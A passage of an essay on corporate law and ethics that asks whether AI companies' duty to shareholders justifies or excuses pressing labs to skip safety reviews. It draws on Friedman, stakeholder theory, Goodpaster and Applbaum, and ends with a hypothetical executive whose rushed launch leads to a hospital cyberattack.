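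The remedies it considers would change how labs pay employees and raise money. Employees could receive fewer shares if the lab missed safety goals, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. But shares usually reach employees within about three years, and some dangers could take longer to appear. A lab could instead borrow through bonds that turn into shares if it abandons its mission, diluting the existing owners' stakes. Finding enough mission-minded lenders to fund a frontier model would be difficult.

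### Do all the labs follow the market?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favor of money. They do so, she argues, because AI costs so much that every developer has to keep investors interested.

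The word "any" is too strong. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. It gave selected organizations access so they could fix their systems first. Early that year it also refused to drop its limits on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

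Both examples have limits as evidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the organizations that received Mythos, so the partners didn't have to wait for it, and a reputation for caution can attract business customers. Still, in both cases Anthropic gave up sales it could lawfully have made. Three companies are too few to show that legal form makes no difference, especially when they compete for the same customers and chips.

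Lévesque's broader point fits most of the evidence, and it weakens the fiduciary defence. She finds that labs whose directors are allowed to put the public first do not race noticeably less than Alphabet, though they should if a duty to shareholders were what made companies race. That suggests the pressure comes mainly from competition and the need for capital, which would remain even if every partner's directors were released from their duty.

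### The labs' reply about capital

Both labs would answer that raising money serves the mission, because a careful lab that runs out of money leaves the field to less careful ones. OpenAI justified its move to a for-profit structure by saying that donations and capped profits couldn't pay for AGI. Anthropic has long argued that it needs to build frontier models to study their dangers and to influence how others build theirs.

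This is a reasonable argument, and OpenAI's history supports part of it, since its founders realized as early as 2017 that they needed far more computing power. But it has no obvious limit, because a lab could defend almost any launch by saying that the revenue will pay for safety research later, just as an executive at a partner company can defend almost any launch as good for shareholders.

Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing shows how far a lab could take the argument from shareholder duty. He says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Many people who worry about AI consider closing the loop the riskiest thing a lab could do. A board that put the mission first would state beforehand what test result would make it delay a model and how much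 revenue it was prepared to lose. If a partner then asked for an earlier date, the directors would already have an answer that didn't depend on how badly they needed the next payment.

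## Friedman and the Business Roundtable: whom managers should serve

The law gives a partner's directors plenty of freedom to wait for a safer model. An executive who hurried a lab could still argue on moral grounds that the money belongs to shareholders and that managers should not spend it on strangers' safety. The economist Milton Friedman (1970) made the best-known version of this argument in *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for *The New York Times Magazine*. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, appeared to take the opposite view by announcing that companies should serve all their stakeholders.

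### Friedman's argument

Friedman held that only people, not "business" as a whole, can have responsibilities, so he asked what a corporate executive owes and to whom. He wrote that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the company as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within society's basic rules.

Suppose an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. Friedman thought the executive would be spending someone else's money. It is the shareholders' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise and the employees' if wages fall. In his view, the executive is in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it.

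Friedman argued that taxing and spending are jobs for government, which has elections, legislatures and courts to control them. An executive who took on these jobs would be unelected and "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist." Someone who knows how to run a company may also not know how to solve a social problem such as inflation. Some people said that such problems were too urgent to wait for politicians. Friedman replied that these people had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way undemocratically.

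Friedman's argument has some appeal when applied to AI. He would leave decisions about safety to elected governments, and many people who fear the technology also dislike the idea of a few executives deciding what is safe enough for everybody. But an executive who launches a model early is also making that decision.

Friedman's comparison with a tax fits charity better than safety. A company that gives $500 million to a hospital uses shareholders' money to help other people, while one that gives up $500 million to finish testing a model is trying not to injure them. If the company launches early and outsiders bear most of the harm, it imposes a burden on them for someone else's benefit without giving them a vote. Friedman praised the ideal free market because everyone in it cooperates voluntarily, but a patient whose hospital shuts down in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with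 the lab or its partner.

Friedman accepted that markets need some government. But his pollution example suggests he would have told a partner's executives to launch if doing so was legal and profitable, and to let critics try to change the law.

Under Friedman's argument, a cautious executive also has several options. Friedman did not object to a company helping its community if it expected to gain in the long run, though he disliked calling this social responsibility. Directors who delay a model because a disaster would be expensive are doing what he recommended. He also recognized that owners can set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital or a school. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic bought shares in companies with a stated public benefit purpose, so his argument gives those companies' directors no reason to ignore that purpose. An executive who objects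 to a company's work on grounds of conscience can also leave.

### Law, custom and lobbying

Friedman told companies to seek profit only within "the rules of the game," which he described as "open and free competition without deception or fraud." He also expected executives to follow the law and "ethical custom." According to a review of later work in business ethics, published in the *Book Reviews* section of the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, both defenders and critics of the shareholder view have misread it as permission to do anything profitable and legal.

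The ban on deception rules out some ways of hurrying. A partner couldn't skip a safety review and then tell customers that the model had passed one, however much the launch would earn.

Ethical custom is harder to apply because Friedman didn't say what it included, and a new technology has few customs. Aircraft makers and drug companies expect to finish safety tests before they sell anything. But software companies often release a product early and fix it later, and an executive who wanted to hurry would naturally think of an AI model as software.

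Leaving safety to the law works only if the law can keep up. When Friedman wrote, the United States was about to open the Environmental Protection Agency and pass a much stronger Clean Air Act, but factories and cars had already been polluting the air for decades. California's law on frontier AI took effect more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, and developers still don't need permission to launch a model.

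Companies also try to influence the law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks, and Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models. Those positions were arguable, but an executive who has lobbied against safety regulation can't very convincingly say that safety is the government's job. Friedman's essay doesn't address this problem, because he was writing about companies that obey rules set by others.

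### What is special about shareholders?

Friedman assumed that shareholders own the company and that managers work for them. The philosopher John Boatright (1994), in *Fiduciary Duties and the Shareholder-Management Relation*, argued that managers' fiduciary duty to shareholders rests on public policy rather than on ownership or a contract.

Owning something doesn't usually oblige other people to devote themselves to the owner's interests. A shareholder also has less control over a company's property than a shop owner has over a shop. A Microsoft shareholder can sell the share or vote it, but can't take a server from the company's data centers. The idea that managers have agreed to act as shareholders' agents also fits Microsoft poorly. A real estate agent takes instructions from the client who hired her, but Microsoft's shareholders elect directors, who hire Nadella and tell him what to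 do.

Boatright traced the public policy argument to a 1930s debate between the law professors Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd. Dodd thought companies should serve society as well as make a profit. Berle answered that until someone offered a clear and enforceable alternative, weakening the duty to shareholders would leave managers with too much unchecked power. On this view, managers should put shareholders first because doing so is useful to society, not because shareholders have a natural right to it.

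If fiduciary duty exists because it makes companies more useful to the public, an executive can't easily cite it as a reason for endangering the public. A defender of the executive could reply that a rule is useful only if managers follow it consistently, without asking each time whether the public would gain. This is a good argument for a strict rule against managers enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, but a weaker one for launching quickly, which no such rule requires.

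### Shareholders who care about more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept Friedman's view that managers should do what shareholders want, but argue that shareholders want more than money. People who own shares also buy electric cars and fair trade coffee, partly out of concern for others. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want a company to do the same.

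Friedman argued that the company should make the money and let shareholders give it away if they like. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, since shareholders can donate themselves, but disagree when only the company can prevent the harm. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who gave her dividends to a gun control campaign might achieve less than Walmart could by not selling the magazines. Similarly, a Microsoft shareholder can't use a dividend to run a safety test that OpenAI has skipped.

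They turn this into a simple model of how shareholders would vote. Each shareholder gives harm to other people some weight, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. Someone with a λ of 0 cares only about profit, while someone with a λ of 1 counts a dollar of harm to others as heavily as a dollar of profit. A shareholder votes for the harmless option if

λ > extra profit from the harmful option ÷ damage it does.

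Suppose a company can make $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage, or make $100 and cause none. The polluting option earns $50 more, so a shareholder votes against it only if λ is above 50/60, or about 0.83.

Hart and Zingales want companies to let shareholders vote on broad policy questions, perhaps only when holders of about 5% of the shares support a proposal. They admit that shareholders may disagree so much that maximizing market value is the best practical compromise. They also worry that managers could use ethics as an excuse to serve themselves. But they think Friedman is right only if people can separate a company's profit from the damage it does, or if governments make companies pay for all of that damage, and they find neither condition very plausible.

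A later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022), describes a dramatic rise in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in ways that may reduce market value. But at Alphabet and Meta, the founders could outvote all the other shareholders. A bigger weakness of the theory is that most of the people an AI model might harm own few shares or none. If shareholders don't much care about those people, then under Hart and Zingales's rule the company should still launch the model.

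Hart and Zingales also discuss Martin Shkreli, who used the fiduciary defence openly. As chief executive of the drug company Turing, he raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold and said that Delaware law required him to do everything he could to maximize his shareholders' return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could easily have refused to raise the price on the grounds that it would ruin the company's reputation. They complain that the press reported his claim as if it might be right.

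In their model, competition among many firms can lower prices and shrink the profit from doing harm, so shareholders give up less by voting against it. By the same logic, if several labs are about to release equally good models, a lab may lose almost no profit by waiting a month to launch.

The result is less reassuring when only two companies compete. If one chooses a cleaner but more expensive method, it may lose the whole market to a rival that does even more damage. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would do anyway, and leave the question open.

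### Heath on competing fairly

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks Friedman noticed only a few of the conditions that make competition good for society. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his argument in its review of his book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*. Society lets companies pursue profit because, in a well-run market, they usually have to make something better or cheaper to earn more. But a company can also earn more by leaving outsiders to bear its costs or by keeping customers ignorant. Economists call these cases market failures, and Heath objects to profiting from them because doing so "undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation."

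Heath has nothing against tough competition. A football player about to kick the winning field goal shouldn't stop to ask how he would feel if the other team did that to him, and neither should a gas station owner who is about to cut prices. But good players don't cheat or exploit loopholes in the rules. Heath adds that companies have a duty not to oppose regulation that corrects market failures.

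Heath's view fills the gap Friedman left on lobbying. On this view, whether Google was wrong to oppose SB 1047 depends on whether the bill would have corrected a market failure or just made AI more expensive to develop. People could honestly disagree about that. It would be harder to defend a company that privately thought the bill would work and opposed it because it would cost money.

Heath also argues that acting on someone else's behalf can require a manager to do something morally permissible, but can't make a morally forbidden act permissible. A duty to shareholders might therefore oblige Nadella to bargain hard with OpenAI, but it couldn't justify deceiving the people who use OpenAI's models.

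The reviewer doubts that Heath gives companies much reason to give up legal profits to make the market work better, especially if their rivals wouldn't. Endörfer and Larue (2022) object in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath's approach allows some serious harms even in a perfectly competitive market. A market is efficient when nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off, and some people could still be very badly off in such a market.

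Heath's approach nevertheless handles an early AI launch better than Friedman's, because leaving outsiders to bear the harm from a disaster is a standard example of market failure. A partner can't use it to work out exactly how much testing to do, since nobody knows how large the risk is.

### The Business Roundtable and stakeholder theory

On August 19, 2019, the Business Roundtable published a new statement of corporate purpose. According to Chief Executive's *CEOs in Business Roundtable ‘Redefine’ Corporate Purpose To Stretch Beyond Shareholders*, 181 chief executives signed it, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, which now invests in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Since 1997 the association had said that corporations exist principally to serve their shareholders. The signatories committed to delivering value to customers, investing in employees, dealing fairly with suppliers, supporting communities,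 protecting the environment and generating long-term value for shareholders.

Bainbridge (2021) said the new statement had a "much broader conception of corporate purpose" than the old one. Five years after it was published, the State Financial Officers Foundation complained in a letter (SFOF, 2024) that the statement's signatories had "assumed that they knew better" and had listed shareholders last.

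The Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019), published as a newspaper advertisement, said that boards must remain firmly committed to their duty to shareholders, which "fully aligns" with serving other stakeholders. The fiduciary defence assumes instead that shareholders' needs can force a company to act against everyone else. A company that signed the statement would struggle to use this defence without explaining why serving shareholders no longer aligned with serving other stakeholders.

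The statement borrows its language from stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman set out in a 1984 book. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, say that managers must consider the legitimate interests of everyone who can affect or be affected by a company's activities. That includes shareholders, so contrasting them with stakeholders is like contrasting apples with fruit. A company makes money by getting customers, workers, suppliers and investors to cooperate, and it will lose them if it treats them badly.

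Freeman and colleagues also warn that, at its worst, maximizing shareholder value means using shareholders' claims "to excuse violating the rights of others." They consider shareholders' rights prima facie, meaning that other people's rights can outweigh them. They also think managers who believe they answer only to shareholders will find it easier to rationalize harming other people. They cite the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but acknowledge that defenders of shareholder primacy condemn those companies too.

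One of their examples of a company run on stakeholder principles was eBay. Six years later, eBay persuaded a Delaware judge that craigslist's owners had to promote craigslist's value for its stockholders. A company can evidently value its own customers and workers and still insist on shareholder primacy at companies in which it owns shares.

### What the signatories did next

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School tested whether the Roundtable's statement had changed anything. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had joined the statement. They reasoned that companies with a new purpose would change how they described and rewarded their directors' work.

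Two years later, most of the companies' governance guidelines still reflected shareholder primacy, and companies that had updated theirs generally hadn't given stakeholders more weight. Only one company's bylaws mentioned stakeholders in a relevant way. None of the companies tied directors' pay to how well stakeholders did, and all paid directors in ways that strongly aligned directors' interests with shareholders'.

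Shareholders also submitted proposals asking 26 of the companies how they were carrying out the statement, and all 26 opposed the proposals. Most said that joining hadn't required any such changes. By July 2021 Boeing, whose directors were then being sued over the 737 MAX crashes, no longer appeared on the list of signatories. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was "mostly for show." Zingales, who wants companies to consider their shareholders' moral views, had earlier called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite," Fortune (2021) reported.

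The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, disagreed, writing in 2020 that companies had "held to their commitments," though he was judging his own members. The 2019 advertisement contains a better reply. It said that the old wording did not accurately describe how the chief executives were already working to create value for all their stakeholders. If so, they had little need to change course. That would clear them of hypocrisy, but it would also mean that the statement gave stakeholders nothing new.

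A fairer criticism of the study is that it examined documents and directors' pay rather than how companies treated people. A company can raise wages or make a product safer without amending its bylaws. In *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, Dammann and Lawrence (2024) used commercial and hand-collected data to examine whether the endorsements were a meaningful signal or just talk. They note that some critics also worried that chief executives might use stakeholders as an excuse to benefit themselves.

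In *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (The Lipton Archive, 2020), the prominent corporate lawyer Martin Lipton had already defended stakeholder governance against an earlier article by Bebchuk and Tallarita. Lipton has long argued that boards need protection from impatient investors to build companies that last. Such protection could help a board delay an AI model, but it would equally protect a board that wanted to spend recklessly on a faster one.

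Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) suggested in *The Wall Street Journal* that corporate leaders might use stakeholder language to relieve pressure for regulation. Their study can't prove a motive, but Freeman and colleagues themselves say that one reason to create value for stakeholders is to avoid "the folly of regulation." Heath would regard regulation as sometimes necessary. A partner's voluntary safety promises could serve the same purpose, so legislators shouldn't treat them as a substitute for a law.

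### An early launch or a delay

The earlier example of a partner choosing when to launch a model shows how much the theories differ in practice. After subtracting its tenth of the expected harm, the partner would gain $1.85 billion by launching now and $1.44 billion by waiting. Other people would bear $1.35 billion of expected harm if it launched now and $540 million if it waited.

| View | What the partner should ask | Answer in this example |
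|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Which choice earns more within the law and ethical custom? | Launch, unless custom forbids it |
| Hart and Zingales | How would shareholders vote? | Wait, if most have a λ above about 0.51 |
| Heath | Would launching still pay if the partner bore all the harm? | No, so wait |
| Freeman | Can the partner find a plan that works for everyone affected? | It depends on who is affected and how |

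The 0.51 is the partner's extra $410 million divided by the extra $810 million of harm to others. Shareholders could therefore care about strangers just over half as much as about their own money and still vote to wait. Only Friedman's answer clearly favors launching, and it would change if the partner expected to bear enough of the harm itself.

Freeman's answer is the vaguest, and a critic could say that it isn't an answer at all, because stakeholder theory doesn't rank the people whom managers should serve. Loewenstein and Geyer (2021) argue that decisions become "more difficult and problematic" once directors move away from shareholder primacy. Heath has a similar complaint. He compares a company run for all its stakeholders to a state-owned company, which has too many goals and too many bosses, and he expects the best-organized groups to get the most attention.

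Stakeholder theory could easily support a fast launch of an AI model. Customers may want the model now. Employees who own shares may want it too, and they were among the "superstakeholders" whose pressure helped return Altman to OpenAI. Chip suppliers want more orders. A hospital might use the model to find cancers sooner, in which case delaying the launch for three months of testing would also lead to deaths. But the people at risk from a rare disaster are scattered, and most don't know that anyone is making a decision that affects them.

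Freeman and colleagues think critics exaggerate the ranking problem. Even managers who serve only shareholders have to persuade workers and customers to cooperate, and many successful companies have reconciled different groups' interests. Their argument holds for ordinary disputes over wages or prices, where each group can leave if it gets a bad deal. But someone who has never used an AI model can't protect herself from it by taking her business elsewhere.

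Their theory is more useful for finding a compromise than for choosing between two dates. For example, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview helped some of the organizations most exposed to the danger. A partner could agree to a similar limited release and still earn some revenue during the delay.

Freeman and colleagues also point out that customers and suppliers are often willing to share the risk of testing a new product. But they can agree to share only a risk they know about. People in India who used Bing in 2022 reportedly didn't know that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 on them.

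## Whether a duty to shareholders excuses harm

Even if the law were as strict as the defence claims, and courts punished directors who didn't choose the lawful option that earned shareholders the most, people hurt by an early launch could still ask why a company's obligations to its investors should matter to them. An executive could answer that the duty made it right to press the lab to launch early, or that doing so was wrong but the duty removes some or all of the blame.

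### Justification and excuse

In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1961) distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone accused of doing something bad can justify it, by admitting they did it but arguing that it was good or at least permissible, or excuse it, by admitting that it was bad but denying full responsibility. In Austin's example, someone drops a tea tray. Saying that the crash prevented a family row that was about to break out is a justification, while saying that there was a wasp is an excuse.

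Austin noticed that "blame" can mean two things. When we blame someone for breaking a vase, we may be disapproving of the breakage or holding the person responsible for it. When Steven Bartlett suggested to Hinton that "we almost can't blame the company," he could have meant that a company ought to pursue profit or that it can't help doing so.

The fiduciary defence gets much of its appeal from shifting between justification and excuse. When asked whether the launch was right, an executive says that managers must be loyal to the people whose money they look after, which sounds like a justification. When asked about the people the model harmed, the same executive says that nobody had any choice. That sounds like an excuse, and an executive who pleads an excuse has already conceded that the launch was wrong. Austin accepts that people can combine the two, and lawyers often do, but each has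 to succeed on its own.

Whether the duty justifies the harm or only excuses it also affects how the executive should act afterward. An executive with a good justification would do the same again, but one with only an excuse should regret what happened and want to remove the cause, in this case by asking shareholders to change the company's charter.

The business judgment rule provides neither a justification nor an excuse. Baron points out in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both clear a person of blame, at least partly, while diplomatic immunity doesn't. A diplomat who runs over a pedestrian may escape a trial and still be entirely to blame. Similarly, directors who win under the business judgment rule may still be to blame for the harm their decision caused, because the judge declined to second-guess the decision and did not determine whether it was right.

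### What shareholders can ask a manager to do

The defence justifies harm only if shareholders can give managers permission to endanger other people. The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1991 that they can't. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, quotes his principle that I can't ethically "hire done on my behalf what I would not (ethically) do myself." Goodpaster called it the Nemo Dat Principle, after a Latin maxim of property law that nobody can give what they don't have. Shareholders can't give a manager a moral permission they lack, just as a thief who sells you a stolen car can't make you its owner.

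If one person owned all of an AI partner and phoned the lab to demand that it skip a safety review so she could get her money sooner, hardly anyone would think her ownership made this acceptable. Dividing her shares among a million people and hiring a manager to make the call doesn't seem to make the demand more acceptable. It might make it worse, since, as Elhauge argues, shareholders are insulated from the social and moral pressures that managers feel. The manager may also be the only person who knows enough to object.

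Von Kriegstein allows some exceptions, such as a person who shouldn't handle certain toxic chemicals but may hire an expert to do it, because the expert's training protects other people. Managers often have skills that investors lack, but these usually aren't skills that keep outsiders safe. In an AI partnership, the people with those skills are mostly the engineers and testers who carry out the safety review, so the exception is a reason to listen to them.

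Goodpaster's principle doesn't specify how much risk shareholders may ethically impose on others, and every business imposes some. A sole owner could reasonably sell a well-tested model that might still cause an accident, and so could her manager. The principle only forbids a manager to use shareholders' interests to justify a risk that would otherwise be unreasonable.

In *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, Mejia (2019) argues that Goodpaster and von Kriegstein pass too many of shareholders' duties on to managers. Some duties apply on every occasion, such as the duty not to enslave anyone. Others, such as charity, leave people free to choose when and how to fulfill them, partly according to their own inclinations. Mejia thinks managers inherit all the duties of the first kind but should generally leave charity to shareholders. He still considers himself a defender of shareholder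 primacy, properly understood.

A safety review is more like refraining from injury than like charity. A company has some choice about which tests to run and for how long, but that doesn't make testing optional. Similarly, a driver can choose among many safe speeds, but she isn't free to drive dangerously because she has already been careful enough that week. The right amount of care to take not to injure strangers is open to argument, but nobody may skip it altogether because the delay would be expensive. On Mejia's view, managers would inherit that duty of reasonable care.

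Goodpaster's principle also counters an executive's claim to have been torn between loyalty and the public good. Heath's rule against profiting from market failures leaves some room for this claim because he treats the rule as part of a manager's own professional ethics, so a manager could say she broke it out of loyalty to shareholders. Von Kriegstein argues that the rule applies first to shareholders, since they are the ones seeking a profit, and that managers inherit it from them. Loyal managers pursue only their shareholders' legitimate interests, so causing harm that the shareholders had no right to cause wouldn't be loyal.

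### Promises to one person and harm to another

A defender could drop the idea of inherited permission and argue that managers have promised to serve shareholders, and that people should keep their promises. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) imagines two countries to show what is wrong with this argument.

In Badland, everybody is selfish. Avarice tricks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's home, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. In Roland, people do the same things to one another, but always on behalf of a client. The woman who sells the worthless painting believes she owes its owner the best price. A lobbyist gets a law passed that lets his client dispose of poison quickly, despite the danger to somebody's health. He thinks it would be wrong to do less. The people of Roland do as much damage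 as the people of Badland, but they are proud of their professional virtue.

Applbaum asks how someone can have an obligation to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for himself. A promise to the client can't be the whole answer, because a contract killer also makes such a promise. He concludes that "a promise to wrong another has no moral force."

The law of contract has a similar rule. The legal scholar Richard Epstein explains that two people can't increase their rights against everyone else by making an agreement, because they could then impose a burden on a third person without that person's consent. Epstein, a defender of free markets, calls this rule one of "the building blocks of civilisation." Microsoft's shareholders and managers can agree on almost anything between themselves, but their agreement doesn't reduce what either group owes to a hospital patient who never consented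 to it.

Promises change what we owe people. If you agree to look after a friend's daughter, you should spend the afternoon with her, even if another child might enjoy your company more. But your promise doesn't allow you to take another child's medicine to give to her. Managers can likewise put shareholders ahead of strangers when deciding whom to benefit, but that doesn't entitle them to injure the strangers.

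### Defence lawyers and other adversaries

The best argument for the executive comes from jobs in which society seems to want people to ignore part of morality. A defence lawyer may believe that her client is guilty and still try to get him acquitted. She may cross-examine a truthful witness so well that the jury stops believing him. This would be cruel outside a courtroom, but most people accept it because the prosecutor works just as hard for the other side and a judge controls them both. If every defence lawyer acted on her opinion of her client, innocent people would lose their protection.

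Von Kriegstein compares business to a soccer tournament held to entertain spectators, and the comparison partly holds. The players should try to win, because a match in which they all tried to be entertaining would probably be dull. By analogy, an executive at a lab's partner company should press for speed and let the lab's safety team press for caution. Regulators can protect the public, and courts can compensate anyone who gets hurt. Each person has a manageable job, and the result may be better than if everyone tried to weigh everything.

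Applbaum takes this argument seriously and identifies three versions of it. In the strongest version, everyone does better if all participants pursue narrow aims. In a more limited version, it would be best if nobody pursued narrow aims, but once some people do, the others should too. Soldiers and lawyers often rely on this version. The weakest version is only that the institution anticipates the bad effects of partisanship and neutralizes them.

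The strongest version fails for an AI launch if much of the harm falls on outsiders, as in the earlier examples. The more limited version may appeal to executives who say their rivals are already racing, but it doesn't fit their situation well. When one side in a trial hires an aggressive lawyer, the other side needs one for protection, but a second AI lab that starts to race doesn't make the people endangered by the first any safer, and may endanger them too.

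That leaves the weakest version, which depends on other people being able to stop a dangerous launch. Applbaum says anyone who uses such an argument must explain how partisan conduct leads to a good result and show that the necessary conditions are met.

| Check | In a criminal trial | In an AI launch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who speaks for the other side | A prosecutor with staff and legal powers | A safety team, employed by the lab; usually nobody for outsiders |
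| A neutral decision-maker | A judge and often a jury | Usually none, since the lab's own board decides |
| Access to the evidence | Rules on disclosure and testimony | The lab has most of it and chooses much of what to share |
| A chance to prevent the harm | The verdict comes before the punishment | California and the EU don't require permission to launch |
| A chance to correct mistakes | Appeals | Lawsuits and product changes, after people have been hurt |

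AI launches have some checks, such as OpenAI's safety committee and California's rule on published safety plans, but these checks are much less independent than a judge. Criminal trials often lack adequate checks too, particularly when a badly paid public defender has hundreds of clients, and the case for an aggressive prosecutor is then weaker as well.

Duty to shareholders is an even weaker excuse for an executive who presses a lab to skip its safety review, because the review was supposed to make it safe for her to care only about speed. She is like a lawyer who hides evidence from the court and then says the court was responsible for finding the truth. She could properly argue that the review should take two weeks rather than six and then accept the decision, as a lawyer may argue that a judge should exclude a document. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for a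 decision.

Applbaum doesn't think even a system with good checks would settle the matter. It may be good for a society to contain many conflicting opinions, but that gives nobody a reason to spread what he believes to be false. An institution may be right to allow something that a person in it would be wrong to do, and he thinks this gap is widest when the person deceives or coerces someone. He also rejects attempts to escape the problem by redescribing the act. A lawyer who calls a lie "zealous advocacy" has still lied, and an executive who speaks of a "reduced time to market" may also have exposed hospitals to a danger she had been warned about.

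Some scholars of legal ethics give professional roles more weight. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, the first generation of philosophers in the field tended to agree with Applbaum that lawyers must justify their conduct in ordinary moral terms. Later scholars have often defended the lawyer's role politically, as part of how people with different moral views live under the same laws. That is a good argument for giving an unpopular defendant a loyal lawyer, since he may otherwise face the state alone, but a shareholder who would have to wait six weeks for a product launch has no comparable need.

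### Coercion, orders and mistakes about the law

Even if the duty doesn't justify the launch, it might reduce the blame. Austin warned that most excuses get us only "out of the fire into the frying pan." He also observed that someone who had no choice may still accept responsibility. An executive could therefore have a genuine excuse and still owe the victims an apology, help and an honest account of what happened.

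"We had no choice" is most naturally a claim of coercion. How much coercion excuses depends on the threat, the harm and whether the person could escape. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has an excellent excuse, because the alternative is death and the bank loses only money. Under American criminal law, duress is generally a defense only when someone threatens death or serious injury, so the threat of losing a job isn't enough. People can be more flexible when they make moral judgments, but they still weigh the threat against what the person did to avoid it.

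Under the imaginary strict duty, a director who refused to press for a launch might have to pay damages, but a director can resign before voting. The harm from a launch could also be far greater than the damages, and it would fall on people who hadn't agreed to any of this. The director accepted the position knowing its terms and was probably well paid. It would be odd if taking a well-paid job excused someone for injuring people when a volunteer would have no such excuse.

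Obedience to orders is a different plea, since the person may not be afraid of anyone and may just think that deciding is somebody else's job. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, acting on orders didn't free a defendant from responsibility but could lessen the punishment. Those crimes were far worse than launching software early, but the reasoning applies more widely because a person who carries out an order still has to decide to do it.

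Applbaum examines the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Sanson served Louis XVI, then executed him and, later, the members of each political faction that lost power during the French Revolution. Someone could defend him as a professional who did a necessary job without imposing his own politics. Applbaum finds that this defence closely resembles what business executives, lawyers and officials say about their own work. If the defence seems inadequate for Sanson, they need to explain why it is better for them.

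British civil servants have a stronger case for obeying orders than executives do, because they serve elected governments and the public would have reason to fear officials who carried out only the policies they liked. Even so, Applbaum argues that civil servants must judge whether a policy is just and legitimate, and that they are sometimes justified in disobeying. Shareholders have less authority than an elected government and rarely give such specific orders. Few, if any, shareholders of a large technology company have ever told its managers to skip a particular test, so an executive who skips one can hardly claim to be obeying them.

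Honest mistakes about the law can also reduce blame. Austin describes a man who means to shoot his own donkey but shoots his neighbor's by mistake. If the man had instead known whose donkey it was but believed that the law required him to shoot it, we would want to know where he got that idea and how hard he had tried to check it.

Criminal courts mostly refuse to accept ignorance of the law as a defence. Morally, it makes sense to be more forgiving of someone who had no good way to find out. That might cover a new employee who has always heard that companies must maximize profit, but a senior executive can ask lawyers. The belief is also convenient for anyone whose bonus depends on the launch, which gives the executive extra reason to check it.

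### An executive who wants to skip the review

Suppose an executive at a lab's partner company runs the division that sells the lab's models. The next model is due to launch on March 1, just before a rival's. An early test suggests that the lab's model could help criminals break into hospital computer systems, and the lab's safety team asks for six more weeks to investigate. The executive reads the result, then tells the lab that her company will hold back a $200 million payment unless it skips the rest of the review. The lab's leaders give in. In April, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's systems, and two patients die. The full review would very probably have found the weakness.

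She knew about the danger, had time to think, and acted to increase her division's revenue. She also knew that no law required her to do it. She is seriously to blame. So are the lab's leaders, who should have refused, and the criminals are the most to blame, but other people's blame doesn't reduce hers.

If a statute really did order managers in her position to demand the earliest profitable launch, with a large fine for refusing, she would be much less to blame, and the legislators who passed it would deserve a good deal of the blame. People usually have a moral reason to obey the laws of a democracy, including foolish ones. If the test had shown only a small risk of minor harm, obeying might even have been justified.

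But she had read a warning about hospitals, and she could have shown it to a regulator, asked a court for more time, paid the fine or resigned. Because she did none of these, the statute only partly excuses her. That excuse also comes from the law's authority rather than from anything special about shareholders, so a statute that ordered the same launch for national defence would excuse her just as much.

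Suppose that no statute is involved, but a chief executive says he will fire an employee unless the model launches on March 1. He becomes a major target of blame, and her blame falls somewhat, depending on what she would lose. If she has several million dollars in savings and could find another job by summer, it falls very little. A junior manager with a sick child and no other health insurance would deserve more sympathy for relaying the same demand. Directors who fear that shareholders will vote them out are usually closer to the employee with savings.

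She might add that resigning would have been pointless, because her replacement would have made the same decision. Applbaum calls this the "no difference" argument and thinks it can be true without justifying much. The argument assumes that people are interchangeable, which is roughly true in a market with thousands of small sellers. But only a few companies can finance a frontier lab, and a senior executive who resigned over a safety review would attract a lot of attention. Even if her replacement would have gone ahead, she is still responsible for her own decision.

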